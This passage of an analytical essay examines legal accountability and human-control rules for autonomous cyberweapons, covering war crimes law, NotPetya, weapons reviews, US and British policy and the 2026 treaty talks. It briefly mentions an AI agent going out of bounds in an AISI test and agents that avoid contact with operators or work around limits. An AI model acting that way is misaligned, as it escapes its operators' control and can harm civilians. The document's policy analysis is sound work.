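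Command responsibility is also weakest for the most independent weapons. Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that effective control is questionable once a weapon is in a network its commander cannot reach, as Stuxnet was, and that it ends if the weapon pursues a goal of its own. They add that a reasonable commander would not release a weapon into surroundings where it was uncontrollable, unpredictable or untested. But command responsibility does not apply without effective control, however unreasonable the release was.

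### War crimes and violations nobody intended

Autonomous software could break the law of armed conflict without anybody wanting it to, because circumstances change after release or because it behaves in a way no test revealed. Criminal law handles such cases badly, as Jain (2021) explains in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*. The ICC can convict people of intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian property, which means launching it at a target they know to be civilian. A soldier who releases a weapon knowing it will hit civilians and wanting it to is guilty, while one with no reason to doubt the weapon is innocent. The law leaves a gap for a soldier who has some reason to worry and releases the weapon anyway, because that soldier was careless or reckless but did not intend to attack civilians.

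Jain argues that the gap is smaller in practice than in theory, because courts almost never have direct access to a defendant's thoughts and have to infer them. If someone stabs another person in the stomach, judges will normally conclude that the attacker meant to kill. War crimes courts make similar inferences. After a shell hit an open-air market in Sarajevo in February 1994, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal noted that there were no military targets nearby and concluded that the attack on civilians had been intentional or reckless. The ICC has asked whether a reasonable person could have believed that the victims were fighters.

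In a cyberweapon case, judges could look at how the software had performed, what precautions its users took and where they released it. They could presume intent if a reasonable commander must have known that the weapon would hit civilians, although the defendant could try to rebut that presumption. "Must have known" is a much stricter test than the "should have known" of command responsibility.

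This would cover a weapon like NotPetya if somebody released it during an armed conflict into networks full of civilian computers, because it damaged what it reached without checking for a military target. It would not cover most AI agents. If an agent had gone out of bounds in one of 35 test runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did at AISI, its commander would have reason to worry, but nobody could say the commander must have known it would attack civilians.

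Jain concedes that this way of inferring intent treats the worst cases of recklessness as intent. He argues that the boundary between the two was never sharp, because it would be odd to convict a soldier who was certain of hitting civilians and acquit one who was 95 per cent sure. The ICC also concentrates on the gravest crimes, so the cases that reach it are likely to be ones where the defendant must have known.

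For the remaining cases, Jain thinks criminal punishment is often the wrong response because the institution is at fault. His example is NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A committee that reviewed the bombing for the tribunal's prosecutor found that NATO had misidentified the building and that its targeting process had failed to catch the error. The committee did not think the aircrew or senior leaders should face charges.

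This argument is persuasive for honest mistakes in a badly run system, but less so for a commander who understood the failed test and went ahead anyway. Many national legal systems punish people who recklessly cause a death, and Jain accepts that states made a political choice when they set a stricter requirement for the ICC.

### The state, and the proposal for war torts

Responsibility is easiest to establish for the state. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies, is the conduct of the state, even when officials exceed their orders. When an officer releases a cyberweapon, the release is therefore an act of the state. The weapon is the means, so attribution does not depend on whether a person or the software picked the target. If private hackers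 release the weapon, attributing the release to the state generally requires showing that the state instructed, directed or controlled them.

An act can be attributed to a state without a guilty individual, but the state is responsible only if it also broke a rule. According to Jain, a state breaches the law of armed conflict if it attacks civilians through negligence or recklessness, but not if it makes an error that a reasonable commander could have made. States also have duties of care, for instance to train their forces and take feasible precautions. A state can breach these duties through poor testing even if everyone involved meant well.

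The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed going further in her 2016 article "War Torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, in which case no one would be guilty of a war crime. She compares this with the Industrial Revolution, when new machines injured people without anyone committing a crime, and tort law developed in response. A war tort would be a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which the state is held responsible. Crootof favours strict liability, under which the state pays even if no one was careless.

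States already owe reparation when they break international law. Strict liability would mainly change the law by no longer requiring victims to show that somebody was at fault. This suits weapons whose makers are scattered and whose code is secret, and it would give states a financial reason to test them properly. But governments would have to accept liability for accidents that current law excuses, and a rich state might treat compensation as part of the price of an attack.

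The legal outcome depends largely on what people knew when they released the weapon. The table covers cases in which the weapon hits civilians during an armed conflict.

| What the commander knew at release | War crime of attacking civilians at the ICC | Command responsibility, if software can be a subordinate | The state under present law | The state under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
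| It would hit civilians | Guilty, if the commander meant it to | Possible, if the commander had effective control | In breach | Pays |
| Must have known, but denies it | Judges may presume intent | Possible, if the commander had effective control | In breach | Pays |
| Had some reason to worry | Not guilty | Possible, if a reasonable commander would have known | In breach if the error was unreasonable | Pays |
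| Had no reason to doubt the weapon | Not guilty | Not liable | Usually not in breach | May have to pay |

### What followed NotPetya

Several governments have acted against Russia over NotPetya, but no court has made it pay for the damage. When the United States and Britain blamed Russia in February 2018, neither government said which rule of international law it had broken. The following month, the US Treasury cited the attack when it sanctioned Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. In July 2020, the European Union sanctioned the GRU unit it held responsible. Sanctions put pressure on a state but do not compensate its victims. Russia has denied involvement.

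In October 2020, the US Justice Department announced the indictment of six GRU officers for NotPetya and other attacks. Prosecutors accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya, so the case covered designers as well as the people who ran the operation. The charges were for ordinary crimes, including computer fraud, wire fraud and damaging protected computers. Although Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict in 2017, prosecutors did not have to prove for these charges that anyone had directed an attack at civilians. They put the losses of just three victims, including a Pennsylvania hospital network, at nearly $1 billion.

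Intent to cause damage would probably be easier to prove than it was with Morris, because NotPetya's makers wrote it to destroy data. Proving who they were would probably be harder. Jain describes tracing cyberattacks as an art that cannot produce certainty. A government can blame a state when the evidence makes its guilt more likely than not, but a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt against each defendant. Jain adds that courts apply this standard less strictly than its wording suggests, citing research in which juries convicted people they thought only 50 to 75 per cent likely to be guilty. No court has tested the evidence in this case. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and none of the six officers is known to have stood trial.

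Under strict liability, victims would not have needed to show that the makers intended or foresaw the damage abroad. But they would still have had to prove that Russia was behind the attack, in a court whose authority Russia accepted.

NotPetya's victims mostly sued their own insurers. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. It held that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a non-military company, whether or not a government was behind it, so the judges did not have to decide who had released NotPetya. The remaining insurers settled with Merck in January 2024.

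## Which rules on human control apply to cyberweapons

No treaty mentions autonomous cyberweapons by name. A state that releases one must still obey general international law, but the rules that apply depend on whether there is an armed conflict. During a conflict, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) limits whom and what the state may attack. At other times, the state must respect other countries' sovereignty and stay out of their affairs, and those rules are much vaguer.

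### Judging an attack before release

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, concludes that users need enough control to be reasonably certain of an autonomous weapon's effects in an attack and to limit those effects as the law requires. Humanitarian law doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon while it runs, but if nobody can reach it after release, the commander must be reasonably certain of its effects beforehand.

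The first duty is distinction, which requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I, whether an object is a military objective depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time", which can change between a weapon's launch and its attack. Suppose a state releases software to disable the controller of an electrical substation that supplies an enemy barracks. If the army has left two weeks later and the substation supplies only a town, the controller still matches the software's decision rule but is no longer a lawful target.

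An honest mistake about the substation would not necessarily be unlawful, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. But a commander who knows that the front is moving and that the weapon may not strike for weeks can hardly be reasonably certain what it will hit.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Because the rule concerns expected harm, a commander can apply it before release. For software that spreads, the forecast has to cover every computer likely to receive it. If a worm crashed one in 1,000 of the computers it infected, an outbreak of 100,000 infections, like Stuxnet's, would crash 100. The harm to civilians would depend on what those 100 computers were doing, which the commander is unlikely to know.

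Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel is hard to apply to a weapon in a closed network, because nobody would learn that either was true. Since nobody can recall an artillery shell, the duty can't require every weapon to be recallable, and the sensible reading is that commanders must consider cancellation when they choose a weapon. A commander then needs a good reason to use software that nobody can stop if a version that an operator can stop would achieve the same result.

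### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

Most of these duties apply only to attacks, which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". Using software to destroy a centrifuge clearly counts as an attack, but states disagree about whether using it to disable a computer without physically damaging it does too.

In 2020 Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said that a cyber operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage or injury. A year earlier, France had said that an operation can be an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily. The ICRC also counts an operation designed to disable a computer as an attack. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts took a middle position, treating a loss of function as damage if repairing it requires new physical components.

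Whether disabling Viasat's modems was an attack depends on the test used. The company reported that the modems were not physically damaged and could be restored with a factory reset, though it shipped tens of thousands of replacements to get customers back online sooner. Disabling them was an attack under France's test but probably not under Israel's, unless the attackers expected physical damage to follow. If it wasn't an attack, Russia's duties toward the network's civilian users would have been much weaker. Fast16 only falsified calculation results, so even in wartime it would have counted as an attack only under a test about as broad as France's.

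Below this threshold, armed forces must still take constant care to spare civilians in their military operations, and hospitals still have special protection. But the duties to verify a target, weigh the harm and cancel if necessary apply only to attacks. A commander who accepts the narrow definition of an attack need not make any of those judgements when releasing software that wipes thousands of civilian computers. This is probably the most serious gap in the wartime rules.

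### What a weapons review has to establish

A weapons review happens earlier and concerns the weapon itself. Britain and Russia are parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires them to carry out such reviews. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Reviewers must reject any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

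Reviewers can test a rifle on one range and expect it to work much the same way on another. With software, a laboratory test is good evidence only about networks that resemble the laboratory's. The lawyers therefore need answers to several questions that a conventional review might not ask:

- What does the software treat as its target, and what civilian equipment would also match?
- What does it do to computers that don't match, including the strain it causes by spreading?
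- What did the designers assume about the network, and how long will those assumptions stay true?
- How does the weapon stop, and does stopping it require a connection?

NotPetya could not have passed, because it did damage without checking for a target. The Morris worm would have failed if anyone had tested how quickly it multiplied. Stuxnet's rule for damage would probably have passed, but its makers would have had trouble showing that they could limit its spread.

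Lawyers reviewing a weapon can also approve it with conditions, such as allowing the operator to release it only if intelligence officers have recently confirmed how the target network is connected. This works well for a cyberweapon built for a specific target, because the lawyers can examine that target, but less well for an AI agent, because they have to rely on test results instead of readable rules.

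Article 36 lets each state decide how to review new weapons. States don't have to allow an outside check or publish the result. The article covers only weapons, means and methods of warfare, so lawyers may never review a tool that an intelligence agency builds to gain access to computers. EternalBlue was such a tool, and others later used it to cause enormous damage.

### Outside armed conflict

The United States and Iran were not at war when Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges at Natanz, and most state cyber operations also take place in peacetime. Humanitarian law does not cover such operations, so the rules on force, intervention and sovereignty apply instead. Haataja explains that, under these rules, whether an operation is lawful generally depends on the nature and extent of its effects.

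The UN Charter prohibits the use of force against another state, and many lawyers think the physical destruction at Natanz was serious enough to qualify. The rule against intervention prohibits a state from coercing another in matters that the other state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its choice of government. Sovereignty is more disputed. Britain has maintained since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids cyber operations that fall short of intervention. France says that even breaking into French systems may violate its sovereignty.

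These rules can fail to cover accidental spread. Suppose a worm meant for one country crashes office computers in another. The crashes are not serious enough to be a use of force, and it would be hard to call them intervention because nobody was trying to coerce the second country. Under the French view, that country could still complain that the worm had violated its sovereignty, but under the British view it might have no complaint.

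Haataja thinks designers can usually make an offensive operation lawful because they know its foreseeable effects. Automatic retaliation is harder to make lawful, since the software would have to make complex legal and factual assessments by itself. Haataja's argument holds for Stuxnet's effect on the centrifuges, but it is too optimistic about the worm's spread, which its designers could not predict from one infection to the next. None of the peacetime rules specifically requires anyone to verify a target or be able to stop a weapon, so a state can comply with them by luck, without controlling the weapon.

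### The American directive that leaves cyber out

The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has exempted cyberweapons from the start. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the 2023 version excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", which is, if anything, broader. The 2023 version also excludes mines and unguided munitions (DefenseScoop, 2023).

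Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) interpreted the original exclusion as permission for less human control, so that the military could respond quickly to computer threats. This interpretation goes somewhat too far, because an exemption from one directive does not permit the military to ignore the law of armed conflict. The directive determines which weapons need an extra review before development. It neither bans nor permits any specific type of weapon, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes that senior review as incredibly rigorous and gives cyberweapons as an example of an exemption.

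Some requirements that would suit cyberweapons well also do not apply to them. For example, the 2012 text called for rigorous hardware and software testing so that a weapon would end an engagement it had not completed within a set time.

Pentagon officials have described the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the earlier CSIS article found that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The official's statement also offers no assurance about cyberweapons, because the directive doesn't cover them. ECHOTRIBBLE, as an Army cyber programme, would be exempt.

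The directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. A cyberweapon run by the agency would therefore fall outside the directive's scope for two reasons.

Other American rules do reach cyberweapons, though most of what is public concerns who approves an operation and who hears about it:

- A 2011 Air Force instruction required lawyers to review cyber capabilities as well as conventional weapons.
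- A federal statute, section 396 of Title 10, requires the defence secretary to give congressional committees the combined results of such legal reviews every quarter. The secretary must also notify them within 48 hours after the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon. Covert action is exempt.
- A 2012 presidential directive that Snowden leaked required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious damage to property.
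- A classified memorandum, NSPM-13, replaced that directive in 2018. Officials said it let the defence secretary approve more operations without returning to the White House.

These rules make a senior person responsible for the decision to attack, and the legal review may identify a badly designed weapon. None of the published text specifies how much a person must decide after launch.

### The 2026 revision

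On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version, which excludes cyberweapons, is the latest published.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) may matter more for AI cyberweapons than the directive does, because its AI policy applies across the military and the intelligence agencies, with no exception for cyber operations. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An agent that contacts its operator as little as possible, from inside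 a network the operator can't reach, would hardly meet that definition. The Pentagon could answer that the requirement is about how people design the system, or it could deal with the problem in the memorandum's classified annex.

The same memorandum removes one possible check by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or prevent its use. Anthropic stopped the Chinese espionage campaign by banning the attackers' accounts. An American supplier that discovered a military agent attacking the wrong network would not be allowed the power to cut off the agent like this.

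The key phrase in the directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", also has no agreed definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. The same question would arise for an AI agent if the enemy moved the targeted software from one server to several, some in a commercial data centre.

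Congress has considered more specific requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would require operators to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would also have to supply adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets, and a new repository would collect failures and near misses. The committee assigned realistic testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two thirds. The draft's requirements would rule out a weapon like Stuxnet if they applied to it, but that is doubtful because the draft would also write the 2023 directive's review process into law, and cyberweapons are exempt from that process.

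### Britain's published principles

Britain's National Cyber Force, which the defence ministry and the intelligence agency GCHQ run together, has been more open about how it conducts offensive operations. In a 2023 paper, it committed to three principles. Operations should be accountable, with legal authorisation and outside oversight; precise in their targets and timing; and calibrated, which means that staff assess the likely impact beforehand, including the risk of escalation.

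Stuxnet's attack on the centrifuges would rate well for precision and calibration because its designers deliberately limited the damage, but its spread to more than 155 countries would be hard to call precise. An AI agent that chose its own route would also be hard to call precise, even if it hit the right machine.

The principles set standards for cyber operations in general but do not set a minimum for human decisions after launch. The American directive sets a standard for autonomy but leaves out cyber. Britain partly fills the gap with its general policy on military AI. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, quotes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", while wider defence ministry doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy should cover AI tools that the defence ministry builds for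 the cyber force, but it is less clear whether it binds GCHQ, which is not part of the ministry.

### The treaty talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose five protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, a majority wanted to start negotiating a sixth, legally binding protocol.

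Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

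In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the week. Early on, most states backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

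An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be legally binding. The Swiss presidency called this a significant step forward. Løvold, who evidently wanted a treaty, thinks the process gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. Both views are fair, because states have agreed to draft an instrument but can still prevent it from becoming law.

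Even a binding protocol might not have covered cyberweapons, which the expert group's 2025 draft never mentions. The wording of the draft's definition suggests a physical weapon that software helps to operate, although a cyberweapon arguably meets it too. The group's 2019 guiding principles also mention cybersecurity only as a way to protect such weapons from hackers. The draft therefore probably leaves out software-only weapons, or at least a state could plausibly claim that it does. Delegates who want to cover them will have to add them explicitly.

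Cyber operations have had their own UN talks since the late 1990s. Haataja points out that states agreed in these talks in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that international law applies in cyberspace, but largely ignored autonomy. A permanent UN mechanism replaced the latest cyber working group after 2025. Autonomous cyberweapons fit in both the cyber talks and the talks on autonomous weapons, so diplomats in each can reasonably leave them to the other.

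### Which control measures work for software

Boulanin and colleagues give the clearest list of practical controls that a treaty or national policy could require. They divide the controls into limits on how people use the weapon, control of the environment, and supervision. They developed the list for weapons in general, and some of the controls apply better than others to software that moves between networks.

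| Measure | A physical example | For software that moves between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the type of target and the task | The weapon attacks only air-defence radars | Works if the target has rare features that software can measure |
| Limit the time | The weapon shuts down after an hour | Works without a connection, but only for the functions the limit covers |
| Limit the place | The weapon stays inside a mapped area | Works poorly, unless the software stays within one known network |
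| Limit the effects | A smaller warhead | Works for damage to the target, but not for everyone who relies on it |
| Deactivation and fail-safes | A remote stop command | Needs a connection or a condition that the software can detect |
| Control the environment | Keep civilians out of the area | Rarely possible, because someone else runs the network |
| Supervise and intervene | An operator watches a video feed | Needs a connection, trustworthy reports and enough time |

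Boulanin and colleagues argue that the measures are a robust basis for regulation because they are not tied to specific technologies. That is true of limits on targets and time, both of which Stuxnet had, though its stop date ended only its spread, not the sabotage already under way. Control of the environment depends much more on physical space. An army may be able to evacuate a valley or attack at sea, but it can't clear civilian traffic out of another country's network. The nearest equivalent is to attack only a closed military network, which also makes supervision harder.

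When a weapon is software, rules that limit where it can be used have to limit how far it spreads instead. Fast16's designers included such a limit, but nothing in Stuxnet limited who could receive it. A rule that regulated only the time and geographical area of an attack would therefore not cover Stuxnet's spread, which was the part its makers controlled least.

The study recommends combining measures so that some can compensate for weaknesses in others. If nobody can supervise a cyberweapon, the limits on its targets, effects and spread must be stricter. Nobody has specified how strict these limits must be, and they would be hard to enforce on an agent that can work around them.

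### Whether cyberweapons need their own rules

The argument that existing law is enough is stronger than it may sound coming from governments that want a free hand. Haataja concludes that autonomous cyber capabilities raise no legal issues distinct from those of cyber operations in general, except that automatic counterattacks are particularly complicated. Existing law already prohibits a weapon that nobody can aim, whatever software it uses. Rules written for today's AI agents might soon be out of date, and states could treat anything the rules omit as permitted. New rules also wouldn't restrain a government that ignores existing law. NotPetya would have been a very different operation if Russia had followed the existing duty to distinguish military targets from civilians.

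Supporters of separate rules can point to gaps in the present ones. States don't agree on whether wiping a civilian computer is an attack. Outside armed conflict, no rule clearly requires anyone to check a target before the weapon acts. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy exempts cyberweapons, and Haataja finds that states generally have no public policy on them at all. An American commission on AI and national security recommended a policy specifically on AI in cyber operations, which it would have had little reason to do if the general rules were clear.

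The two sides in the treaty debate are partly talking about different things. Humanitarian law is reasonably clear about what a commander may attack in wartime, and a special treaty would add little to that. It is much less clear about the preparation needed before an attack, such as how thoroughly to test a weapon that spreads, or when a description of the target is too old to use. These decisions are the most important ones when nobody can intervene after launch, and at present each state makes them in secret and reviews them itself.

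A treaty on those questions is unlikely soon. States could not agree in November even to negotiate about physical weapons, and inspectors would find another country's code far harder to verify. National policy could change much faster. The Pentagon could remove the exclusion for cyberspace capabilities at any of its yearly reviews, but it would then have to decide what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means for a weapon that nobody can contact.
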